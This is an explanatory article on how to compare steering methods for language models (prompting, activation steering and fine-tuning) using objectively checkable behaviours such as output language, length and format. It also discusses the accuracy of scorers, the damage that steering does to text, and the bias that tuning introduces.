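# Objectively checkable behaviours as ground truth for comparing steering methods

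## What are steering methods, and what would ground truth for comparing them be?

Steering methods are techniques for making a large language model show or avoid a chosen behaviour, such as answering in German, staying under a hundred words, or disagreeing with a user who is wrong. They fall into three families. Prompting changes the model's input text, activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it writes, and fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods the same way but uses the word "steering" only for changes to activations, as many researchers do.

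To find out which family of steering methods works best, we need a way to tell whether the intended behaviour has appeared. A small program can check whether a model is writing in German, but nobody has such a program for honesty. Comparing the methods on German is therefore easier, though the result may not hold for honesty.

### One request, three routes to German

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the example request "List some facts about Lionel Messi". Without intervention, a model will answer an English request in English, but a researcher might want the answer in German.

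A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model computes these probabilities. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it are called activations. A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. The parameters, or weights, determine what each layer computes. They stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations depend on the text.

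Prompting adds an instruction to the request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for controlling output language across 32 languages, tries two versions, "Respond in German" and "Antworte auf Deutsch". Results can shift with the phrasing, as Ostermann and colleagues point out, so a comparison with prompting is always a comparison with a particular prompt.

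Activation steering leaves the request alone and needs a direction to push in. To find one, Stolfo and colleagues run many requests through the model twice, once plain and once with the instruction attached. They record the residual stream at the last token of each input and average the differences. The technique is difference-in-means:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Here h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. Averaging over many requests cancels most of what belongs to Messi in particular and leaves what the instruction contributed. The result, v, is a steering vector. When the model later answers a request that does not mention German, the researcher's code adds the vector to the activations as they pass through that layer:

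h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and their averages are (3, 1) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it. The steering vector is then (2, 0), and steering at a strength of 0.5 changes the activations (0, 4) to (1, 4).

There is a mathematical argument for using the plain average. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) take pairs of activations, one with the behaviour and one without. They prove that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the activations without the behaviour, brings them closest to their counterparts in average squared distance. The theorem is about distances inside the model, so one still has to read the output to find out whether the shifted activations produce good German.

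The name also covers several procedures. *CLaS-Bench* averages activations over 10 million tokens of text in each language and subtracts one language's average from the other's, without using instructions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions that end in either the answer letter matching the behaviour or the opposite one. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

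Papers also define steering strength differently. *CLaS-Bench* scales the vector to length 1 before multiplying it by α. Li and colleagues multiply α by the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. For format instructions, among which they count output language, Stolfo and colleagues compute a new multiplier at each token that brings the activations to the average level they have when the instruction is in the prompt. A strength of 2 in one paper is therefore not comparable to a strength of 2 in another. The strength needs tuning in all of these papers. Too small a value does nothing, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, as judged by both human readers and the model that rated it.

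Steering vectors can also be learned through training. An optimiser adjusts the vector, while the model's weights stay frozen, until adding it makes the desired answers more probable. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features in a very large set. Each feature gives a direction for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with difference-in-means, prompting and fine-tuning.

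For fine-tuning, the researcher collects requests with German answers and trains the model further on them, which shifts its weights to make those answers more probable. The fine-tuned model then answers the Messi request in German without an instruction or a vector. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

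Researchers often recommend activation steering because it takes less computation than fine-tuning, but it takes only slightly less than prompting. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that in a 7-billion-parameter model, a 400-token steering prompt adds about 0.24% to the computation when the whole text is 4,096 tokens long, and about 0.06% at 16,384 tokens. The choice between a prompt and a vector therefore depends mostly on how well each one works.

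Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers use the strongest commercial models mainly to judge the smaller models' outputs.

### Checkable behaviours and fuzzy targets

*CLaS-Bench* checks whether the answer about Messi is in German by passing it to fastText, a small classifier that identifies languages. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a test, IFEval, entirely from instructions that a simple program can check. Its 25 types of instruction include a required language, a word count, a ban on commas and output in the data format JSON. Zhou, Lu and colleagues contrast these with "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear.

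A behaviour is checkable if a fixed program, or a classifier of known accuracy, can decide from the text whether it is present. Length is easy to check. Formality needs a trained classifier, and topic needs either a classifier or a list of words. Turner and colleagues detect talk of weddings by counting nine words, including "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon", so a story about a groom who looks after horses would also count. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are fully verifiable, even on their own list.

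Honesty and sycophancy cannot be checked from the text of a model's output alone. A false statement is dishonest only if the speaker believes something else; otherwise it is a mistake. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, but a model may also agree with a user because the user is right. Researchers usually assess both with a judge model, a second language model that rates the output against written criteria.

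Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, cover this whole range with 50 behaviours, from capitalisation and punctuation, which they say have "clear binary success criteria", to deception and sycophancy, which they call hard to operationalise because they are abstract and depend on context. But they used GPT-4.1 to judge all 50, including behaviours like capitalisation that could have been checked objectively.

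### Why early results could not be compared

Three papers from 2023 did much to establish activation steering, and each tested it in its own way.

| Work | Behaviours | Models | Scoring | Fine-tuning as a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Topic, toxicity, sentiment | GPT-2-XL, OPT, Llama 3 | Word counts, classifiers, ratings by GPT-3.5 | No |
| Li and colleagues | Truthfulness | LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna | Multiple choice, judges fine-tuned from GPT-3 | Yes |
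| Panickssery and colleagues | Seven, including sycophancy and refusal | Llama 2 Chat | Multiple choice, ratings from 1 to 10 by GPT-4 | Yes |

The results are in different units. With the wedding vector at its best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained a wedding word, against about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues steered for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, and raised the average probability of the corrigible answer letter in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 0.57 to 0.83. These figures don't show which technique is stronger. Im and Li complain that different tasks, datasets and protocols make it hard to compare methods directly or to see why one works.

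The form of the test can decide the outcome. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered a Llama 2 model towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when given two lettered options, but when asked the same question without them, it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is only one example, but it shows why success on lettered answers is weak evidence about free text, which is what users see. Pres and colleagues add that many metrics fit only the behaviour they were designed for. For example, counting words from a list can detect talk of weddings, but not an abstract behaviour that has no vocabulary of its own.

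Checkable behaviours remove part of this problem. The same program can score free text from prompted, steered and fine-tuned models, and another laboratory can rerun it and get the same results. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval for similar reasons: human ratings are slow and expensive, and judge models may be biased. Still, common standards have been slow to develop. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that language steering had no standard evaluation before it, and Ostermann and colleagues (2026) still list shared evaluation standards among the field's priorities.

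### What ground truth would have to establish

Ground truth is the set of correct answers used to check a measurement. For a single output, it can be a simple fact, such as that the text is in German. For a comparison of methods, it is which method controls the behaviour better, and no dataset contains that. Researchers infer it from scores, and the inference rests on three claims that people easily confuse.

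**Scorer accuracy** means that the scorer labels outputs correctly. Even the language of an output can be hard to label. For example, a list of entries like "FC Barcelona, 2004–2021" is a reasonable reply to the Messi request but contains almost no German for a classifier to detect. The error rates of real scorers have to be measured.

**A ranking is fair if the score puts the methods in the right order for that behaviour.** Even a flawless scorer does not guarantee this. For example, a vector might be so strong that the model repeats one German word to the end of the page. The classifier correctly labels every answer German, so the method scores 100%. A prompt that yields nine good German answers and one in English scores 90%, so it ranks lower despite producing better answers. The ranking can also mislead if a team tries twenty strengths for its own vector but only one wording for the rival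 prompt.

**The order transfers to other behaviours.** If a vector beats a prompt at German in a fair comparison, the cause could be specific to language, such as an unusually clean separation between languages in the activations. We then couldn't use the result to predict which method works better on sycophancy. This is a question of predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines for AI evaluation as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. For steering, the score should predict how the methods rank on honesty or sycophancy.

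Testing transfer also requires a trustworthy measure of the fuzzy target itself. Psychologists faced that problem with personality, which nobody can verify directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) credits their work with starting the formal study of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Good evidence for each claim separately would not be enough. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported inferences need not make a well-supported chain, because the studies behind them may concern different systems, populations or conditions. In the German case, a classifier that is accurate on newspaper articles may not be accurate on the half-broken sentences of an over-steered model, and the ranking depends on those sentences. Reynolds also observes that a rubric that mis-scores the observed responses has failed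 before anyone tries to extend the result. The following sections therefore test scorer accuracy first, then fair ranking, then transfer.

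## How are language, formality, topic and format scored automatically, and how often are the scorers wrong?

A scorer can wrongly reject an answer that shows the target behaviour (a false negative) or wrongly accept one that doesn't (a false positive). Its sensitivity is the share of successful answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of failed answers that it rejects.

Scorers make more errors the less directly a behaviour can be identified from the characters in the text. A program can search for a comma, but it has to estimate whether a text is German, and it can learn formality only from human labels, which people often dispute.

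### Format, length and keywords

Zhou and colleagues wrote a short checking function for each type of instruction in IFEval. Each function takes the model's answer and the details of the instruction, such as a keyword and how many times it should appear. Depending on the instruction, it counts words, searches for a phrase or parses the answer as JSON, then returns true or false. Accuracy can be calculated by instruction or by prompt, and a prompt counts as correct only if the model followed every instruction in it. The same GPT-4 answers scored 83.6% by instruction and 76.9% by prompt.

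The strict score checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so harmless formatting can cause a false negative. For example, if an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break the match. The loose score checks the original and seven copies that leave out the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The answer passes if any of the eight does. Dropping the first line removes openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it also lets some wrong answers pass. A 110-word answer to a request for fewer than 100 words will pass if its first line has 15 words.

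The difference is large enough to matter when two models or methods have similar scores. *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Portuguese-language models, gives both scores for two OpenAI models. The table lists these scores alongside the original IFEval results.

| Model | Source | Strict, by prompt (%) | Loose, by prompt (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zhou and colleagues | 76.9 | 79.3 | 2.4 |
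| PaLM 2 S | Zhou and colleagues | 43.1 | 47.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* | 83.7 | 88.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* | 81.0 | 83.9 | 2.9 |

The strict check could also favour steering methods that don't put the instruction in the prompt. A prompted model may begin with "Sure, here is the answer in lowercase letters" and fail because of the capital S, while a steered model that never received the instruction has no reason to acknowledge it. Stolfo and colleagues used the loose script for format instructions, which avoids this problem, and counted words or sentences directly for length instructions.

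*CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following test in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a manual audit of 100 of its scoring program's verdicts, and the human agreed with 92. The human accepted all 53 of the program's passes but overturned eight of its fails, one of which occurred because the program's word list lacked some valid connectives. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports closer agreement, with 18 of 19 audited checkers matching the hand labels exactly after one bug fix. The other checker, which had to decide whether an answer named at least two sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 answers. These audits used only 15 to 31 answers per checker, though, and a checker that makes no errors on 15 answers could still have an error rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

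Programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference solution, mostly in mathematics, also wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but that on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general-science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Results also depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the right one. Checking answers is a different task from scoring language or format, but these results are a good reason to publish the exact script behind any "rule-based" score.

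Some of the test items are faulty too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that asks for at least four "#" characters, although the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt asks the model to avoid commas while repeating a sentence that contains them. Faults like these should lower every method's score, mostly without changing how the methods rank.

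Even a correct score can be misleading. In the study by Stolfo and colleagues, about 10% of answers without steering satisfied an instruction the model had never received, for instance because a rephrased sentence happened to have no commas. We therefore have to compare a method's success rate with the rate without steering. A rule also checks only one property, so a hundred random words can pass a word-count check. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centric language models, therefore passes an answer only if it is also coherent and in the right language.

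### Output language

A language identifier takes a text and returns a probability for each language it covers. In fastText, every word and every short run of letters, such as "sch" or "ung", has a learned vector. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains that the program adds up these vectors to represent the text. The program then converts the sum into probabilities and labels the text with the most probable language. GlotLID has the same design but covers more than 2,000 languages. langdetect, which combines letter statistics with rules, covers far fewer.

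Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the tool finds most of the texts in a language and rarely mislabels other texts as that language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight identifiers on lines of web text that volunteers had labelled. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) ran a similar test that included tweets. Both also used FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences. The table gives the average F1 over the languages each tool covers.

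| Identifier | FLORES → web text (Ortiz Suarez and colleagues) | FLORES → tweets (Ojo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 → 68.6 | 95.7 → 71.8 |
| fastText | 92.2 → 72.6 | 93.3 → 71.1 |
| OpenLID | 90.4 → 68.0 | 92.7 → 67.2 |
| langdetect | not tested | 99.7 → 75.7 |

The tools can't be ranked from this table, because each row covers a different set of languages. The averages weight every language equally, so rare languages pull them down, and they don't measure how often the tools misidentify German or Spanish. Informal text also contributes to the drop, because it is harder to identify even in languages with plenty of training data. GlotLID scored 99.7 on the six best-resourced languages in FLORES and 75.4 on the two best-resourced languages in the tweets.

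Short texts full of names are especially hard to classify by language. GlotLID labelled the English line "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a French business listing as Dutch. A list of Lionel Messi's clubs could easily be mislabelled too. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines with fewer than ten characters because many were too short for language identification to be meaningful. Steering studies often score short outputs. For example, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied fastText to texts of at most 50 tokens.

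The language of a few words can be ambiguous. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model towards Italian at the first token only, and asked it for two types of desert. The model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate".

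Closely related languages cause another kind of error. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that sorts web text by language, warns that identifiers can mistake a language they don't cover for a close relative that they do. Human volunteers also had real disagreements about 2.3% of the 67,625 lines that more than one of them labelled for CommonLID, mostly over varieties of Arabic. Anyone who steers a model towards Malay therefore has to decide beforehand whether to count Indonesian output as a success.

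For rare languages, the published accuracies may be too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that GlotLID's only training data for most of these languages is the Bible, and that test sets often consist of religious text too. Chat answers about everyday topics are very different from such text. Large language models do not solve the problem. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on 76 widely covered languages (91.8 against 93.5) but fell far behind on 1,351 languages (70.3 against 90.0).

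### One label per answer or one per sentence

Suppose the answer about Messi has six sentences in German and four in English. A classifier that labels the whole answer will probably return German, so the answer counts as a complete success. If the same classifier labels each sentence, the answer scores 60%. IFEval's language instruction requires the entire response to be in one language, which a single label for the whole answer cannot confirm.

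Language identifiers are very poor at detecting that a text contains two languages. Ojo and colleagues gave several of them sentences that mix languages and took the two most probable labels from each. On sentences mixing English and German, GlotLID named both languages 6.3% of the time and langdetect 5.1%. The best result for any tool on any pair was 16.0%, by OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. This is largely because the tools are designed to output probabilities that add up to 1, so evidence for one language counts against all the others.

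Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, note that researchers either label a whole output or measure the share of its words or lines in the target language. Scoring by word or line detects a model that drifts back into English halfway through, but the classifier makes more errors on shorter pieces of text. Those errors compound if every sentence must pass. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 per sentence and its errors are independent, an answer of ten German sentences passes only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Reporting the average share of sentences in the target language avoids this compounding. Results from two studies are comparable only if both used the same unit.

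The same choice arises with formality. An answer can start formally and end in slang, and a single score will hide the change.

### Reading level, formality and topic

Some style scorers are formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

With 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, the grade is about 10. The Heylighen-Dewaele score for formality uses the percentage of words in each part of speech:

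F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, used both formulas and word count to measure how well language models rewrite texts on request. They chose fixed rules over trained classifiers because rules are deterministic and easy to audit. With a learned scorer, what looks like a model failure might be a scoring error. Fixed rules make the scores reproducible, but this does not establish that the formality formula measures what readers mean by "formal". For example, a text consisting only of nouns gets an F of 100, the highest possible score.

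The alternative is a classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled for formality. It returns the probability that a new text is formal, which Scalena and colleagues used directly as their score. Much of this work relies on GYAFC, a set of informal English sentences from an online question-and-answer site, along with more formal versions written by crowd workers.

Formality classifiers transfer badly from one kind of text to another. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) reports that a classifier trained on another collection of online answers had a correlation of only 0.38 with human judgements on GYAFC sentences. Retraining it with human ratings of 5,000 more sentences from each of the dataset's two subject areas raised the correlation to a still modest 0.56.

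The labels are a deeper problem, because a crowd worker can make a sentence more formal without making it formal. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) found that 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 texts GYAFC labels "formal" passed a standard formality classifier, but only 9.8% of a sample of 1,000 passed when GPT-4o applied a stricter definition. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so 9.8% can't be taken as the true rate, but three human annotators confirmed that the dataset often mixes casual or semi-formal writing with formal writing. Both results make sense if the label means "more formal than the original". A classifier trained on such labels can measure whether steering made a text more formal, but not whether the result is formal enough for a legal letter.

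There may be no correct boundary between formal and informal sentences. Lahiri (2011), in *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality*, treats formality as a continuum and had people rate sentences from 1 to 5 instead of sorting them into two groups. The raters agreed fairly well, so the concept isn't arbitrary. But a yes-or-no score needs a cut-off on that scale, and each team can choose its own.

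*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) compared three trained formality scorers with human judgements of eight rewriting systems. The rank correlation was only 0.33 to 0.42 on single sentences, but the correlation was 0.93 to 0.97 on the average scores of whole systems. Errors on single sentences largely cancel out over hundreds of sentences if they affect all systems equally. This is encouraging for comparing steering methods, which depends on averages, but eight systems are few and the study predates the main work on activation steering.

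Evidence on steered text is harder to find. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards formal and informal language and used GPT-4o-mini to score the output. One fluent speaker for each of four languages also rated 30 texts, and GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with the speakers' ratings at 0.62. Kialy and colleagues call this moderate agreement and describe formality judgements as inherently subjective.

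A word list for scoring topic, like Turner and colleagues' wedding words, misses any passage on the topic that avoids the listed words. A classifier can recognise such passages, but it needs labelled documents to learn from. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) had people label the topic and genre of texts. It compared their genre labels with the original ones, but the texts had no original topic labels, so for topic it could only measure how far the annotators agreed with one another. More context helped, although people still confused academic writing with biographies and textbooks.

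### How steering makes the errors worse

All of these scorers were built from ordinary text, but a strong steering vector can produce text that no person would write. In Scalena and colleagues' Italian experiment, the model wrote a normal Italian sentence about deserts at a steering strength of 1 throughout the answer. At a strength of 4, it wrote "Deserto, il piùo, il piùo' e il più caldo?" and more like it. They describe this output as nonsense made up only of Italian words.

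A fastText classifier would accept scrambled Italian as Italian because it adds up the vectors of words and letter sequences, so word order makes almost no difference. The readability and formality formulas fail in similar ways. If a steered model stops writing full stops, a 200-word text averaging 1.5 syllables per word counts as a single sentence, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade rises from about 10 to 80. A model that repeats one noun gets a perfect formality score. *FineWeb2* notes that GlotLID has special labels for noise, but they cover wrongly decoded files and misread PDFs, not repetitive prose.

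Chang and colleagues removed looping and irrelevant answers before scoring, and these made up at most about 0.3% of the outputs in any test. But they studied prompted and fine-tuned models, and a badly tuned steering vector can break a much larger share of outputs. How best to detect broken text is a separate question.

For a comparison, what matters is whether the errors fall equally on all methods. Let p be the true success rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The scorer accepts a share se of the successes and a share 1 − sp of the failures:

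observed rate = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

If the scorer has the same se and sp for two methods, and se + sp is greater than 1, the observed rate rises with p, so the better method still scores higher, although the gap shrinks. The order can flip only if the error rates differ between methods.

Suppose method A is a prompt, method B is a strong steering vector, and the target language is German. When the prompt fails, the model writes good English, and the classifier wrongly accepts 2% of these outputs. It wrongly accepts 20% of the vector's failures, which are often garbled German.

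| | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.764 |
| Method B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.770 |

In this invented example, method A is better by four points, but the classifier gives method B the higher score. The numbers are not extreme, since the classifier is right about more than 90% of answers for both methods.

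False negatives can cause similar problems. *CAPITU* describes its scores as lower bounds because the audit found no false positives. But if one method uses more bold type than another, a strict checker will underestimate that method's score by more.

### Correcting a score with hand labels

The equation can be solved for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

This gives 0.744 / 0.93 = 0.80 for method A and 0.570 / 0.75 = 0.76 for method B, which restores the right order. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

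Estimating se and sp is the hard part, because published accuracies describe other texts. A team needs a random sample of each method's outputs at the reported steering strength, labelled by people who know neither the method nor the scorer's result. The labellers for *Instruction Stacking Collapse* did not see the scorer's results. If a team samples accepted and rejected outputs separately, it has to weight each group by its share of all outputs before calculating se and sp.

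The sample must contain enough failures, because specificity depends on them alone. In the example, 200 random outputs from method B would include about 48 failures, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.80 only to within 0.11 either way. With 200 labels per method, the corrected gap of four points has a standard error of about three points, so the result is inconclusive. About 450 labels per method would reduce the standard error to two points. This labelling would take one person a few days, far less effort than building most steering methods.

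A quicker check is to read 100 accepted answers from each method. About 6% of the answers that the scorer accepts from method B are really failures, compared with 0.5% for method A, so this would probably reveal that something is wrong with B, even if it could not give a precise correction.

### Which behaviours deserve the word "objective"

A repeatable score can still be wrong. A stricter test of whether a behaviour is objective, suggested by the correction formula, is whether people can agree on the true labels used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

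Format, length, keywords and punctuation are easy to check objectively. Human readers almost always agree with the programs that score them, and when they don't, the cause is usually a bug that can be fixed. Output language can be checked objectively when the target is a well-resourced language without close relatives and the answers are full sentences. Two speakers then rarely disagree about the label, so a hand-labelled sample can show how often the classifier is wrong. Speakers may reasonably disagree about the label when the target is Malay or a variety of Arabic, or when the answer is just a list of football clubs.

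Reading level is objective only in the sense that the same syllable and sentence counts always give the same grade under a given formula. A reader may still find a text with a lower grade harder than one with a higher grade.

Formality and topic are not objectively checkable. Their scorers are trained on human labels that other people would reject, so there is no agreed truth to correct them against. Formality scores can still show that one method shifts style further than another, especially when the difference is large and the text remains readable. But if a paper reports 85% formal answers, that figure is how often one classifier returned "formal", and a classifier trained on different data could give a very different figure.

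## What else must be measured for a comparison to be fair?

The scrambled Italian that Scalena and colleagues got from strong steering passes a language check but contains no information about deserts. Such answers can make up most of a method's score on that check. One method in *CLaS-Bench* uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a model's activations for a language vary most, then pushes the activations along them. When this method steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards Italian, the language classifier accepted 77.7% of the answers, but the answers scored only 13.8 out of 100 for relevance.

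A fair comparison has to measure the damage steering does as well as its successes. It also has to put similar effort into tuning each method, because tuning alone can determine which one scores best.

### Measuring the damage

Relevance is how well an answer addresses the request, and fluency is how natural and coherent the writing is. Researchers usually have a judge model rate both. In *CLaS-Bench*, Qwen3-8B rates an answer 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if partly useful, and 2 if clearly relevant and coherent. Wu and colleagues have their judge give separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

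Even a benchmark of checkable behaviours is therefore rarely fully objective. It might use a fixed classifier to check whether an answer is in Italian, for example, but still rely on a language model to judge whether the answer is useful.

Perplexity needs no judge. It measures how surprising a text of N tokens is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

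If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity, but text that repeats in a loop has a low one, because each repetition is easy to predict after the first few. At a probability of 0.99 per token, the perplexity is 1.01, almost the minimum of 1.

It also matters which model supplies the probabilities. A steered model may assign high probability to its own nonsense, since the vector that caused the nonsense also raises its probability. The unsteered model doesn't have this problem, but it assigns low probability to intended changes as well as to nonsense, such as when an answer about something else mentions weddings. Turner and colleagues even used perplexity to measure success, since, as Pres and colleagues explain, a model steered towards weddings should have lower perplexity on texts about weddings.

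Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steered models on multiple-choice questions from four collections: RACE (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (science) and GLUE (language understanding). On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, difference-in-means changed average accuracy on each collection by at most one percentage point. A PCA vector lowered it by 20 points on RACE and 14 on MMLU. These scores are objective because each question has an answer key, but a model that still chooses the right letter may write poorly over several paragraphs.

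### Combining the scores

Benchmarks often combine success and relevance into a single number with the harmonic mean:

H = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean of the language and relevance scores stays close to the lower score, so a method can't make up for low relevance with a high language score. A method with 0.98 for language and 0.30 for relevance gets 0.46, whereas the ordinary average would give it 0.64. A method with 0.80 for both gets 0.80.

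This also makes the combined score for badly damaged text depend mostly on the judge model and very little on the objective classifier. For the method with 0.98 and 0.30, a ten-point error in relevance, from 0.30 to 0.40, raises the combined score by 11 points, while a ten-point error in language, from 0.98 to 0.88, lowers it by only one.

The result also depends on whether we take the harmonic mean for each answer or only after averaging each measure over all answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are Italian nonsense and the other half are good answers in English. Language and relevance both average 0.5, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 0.5. If we score each answer first, every answer gets 0 because it has a zero on one measure, and the method's score is 0. This is the right result, because the user never receives a useful answer in Italian. Averaging first can never give a lower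 result than scoring each answer first, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. It therefore favours methods whose successes on the two measures fall on different answers.

*CLaS-Bench* averages the language and relevance scores separately across all answers, then combines the two averages. The judge is instructed to ignore the language of the answer, so a good answer in the wrong language earns full marks for relevance. One of the methods tested, linear discriminant analysis, finds the direction that best separates the target language from the others. With English as the target, it scored 48.3 for language and 54.5 for relevance, which combine to 51.3. If the two scores had been combined for each answer before averaging, the result could have been anywhere from about 3, if the relevant answers were mostly in other languages, to 48, if all the English answers were relevant, and the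 published averages aren't enough to determine where in that range it would fall.

Averaging over languages raises the same issue. For difference-in-means on Llama, the benchmark reports 84.5, the harmonic mean of the two averages over 32 languages. The plain average of the 32 combined scores is 81.9. For the other model, Aya Expanse, it reports the plain average, so the two models' reported scores are not directly comparable.

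Wu and colleagues first score each answer by taking the harmonic mean of its three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, and ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. This handles the Italian example correctly, but the result depends heavily on how the judge decides between a 0 and a 1.

How much relevance a method loses as control increases depends on the steering strength, so no single number can show it. In the same study, the instruction rating fell for every method as the strength rose. When the vector acted on an earlier layer, the concept rating first rose and then fell. Reporting each rating at several strengths lets readers choose their own balance between relevance and control.

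### How tuning can pick the winner

Most teams try several steering strengths and report the best. If they use the test questions to choose it, some of its measured advantage will be luck. Suppose 14 strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and a team tests each on 50 questions. If the results are independent, the best of the 14 will score about 62% on average. A prompt with the same true success rate, tested in only one wording, will average 50%. Results from the same questions are partly correlated across strengths, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

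Choosing the steering strength on one set of questions and reporting results on another keeps a lucky choice from inflating the scores. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five to choose the strength and five to report results. Im and Li also chose strengths on separate validation data. *CLaS-Bench* took its layers and strengths from its own experiments and mentions no separate tuning questions, but with 2,240 question-and-language pairs for each target language, luck probably added little to its scores.

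Separate data removes the luck, but a method given a longer search still has an advantage. In the study by Wu and colleagues, each vector had 14 chances per concept, while prompting had one prompt, written by a language model. *CLaS-Bench* searched over layers and strengths for difference-in-means, choosing layer 20 and a strength of 5 on Llama, and layer 4 and a strength of 10 on Aya Expanse. It tested prompting with two fixed wordings, and the choice between them made a large difference on Llama. For Danish, the English instruction scored 80.6 and the Danish one 47.7. For Japanese, the Japanese instruction scored 72.6 and the English one 48.0. Researchers who search over layers could also search over wordings.

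A comparison with unequal tuning can still be informative when the less tuned method wins. If a single untuned prompt beats a vector tuned over 14 strengths, tuning the prompt would probably widen its lead. But if the tuned vector wins, the extra search might be the reason. *On representation steering* recommends that researchers always start with a prompting baseline. For a fair comparison, that baseline should be a prompt that someone has tried to improve.

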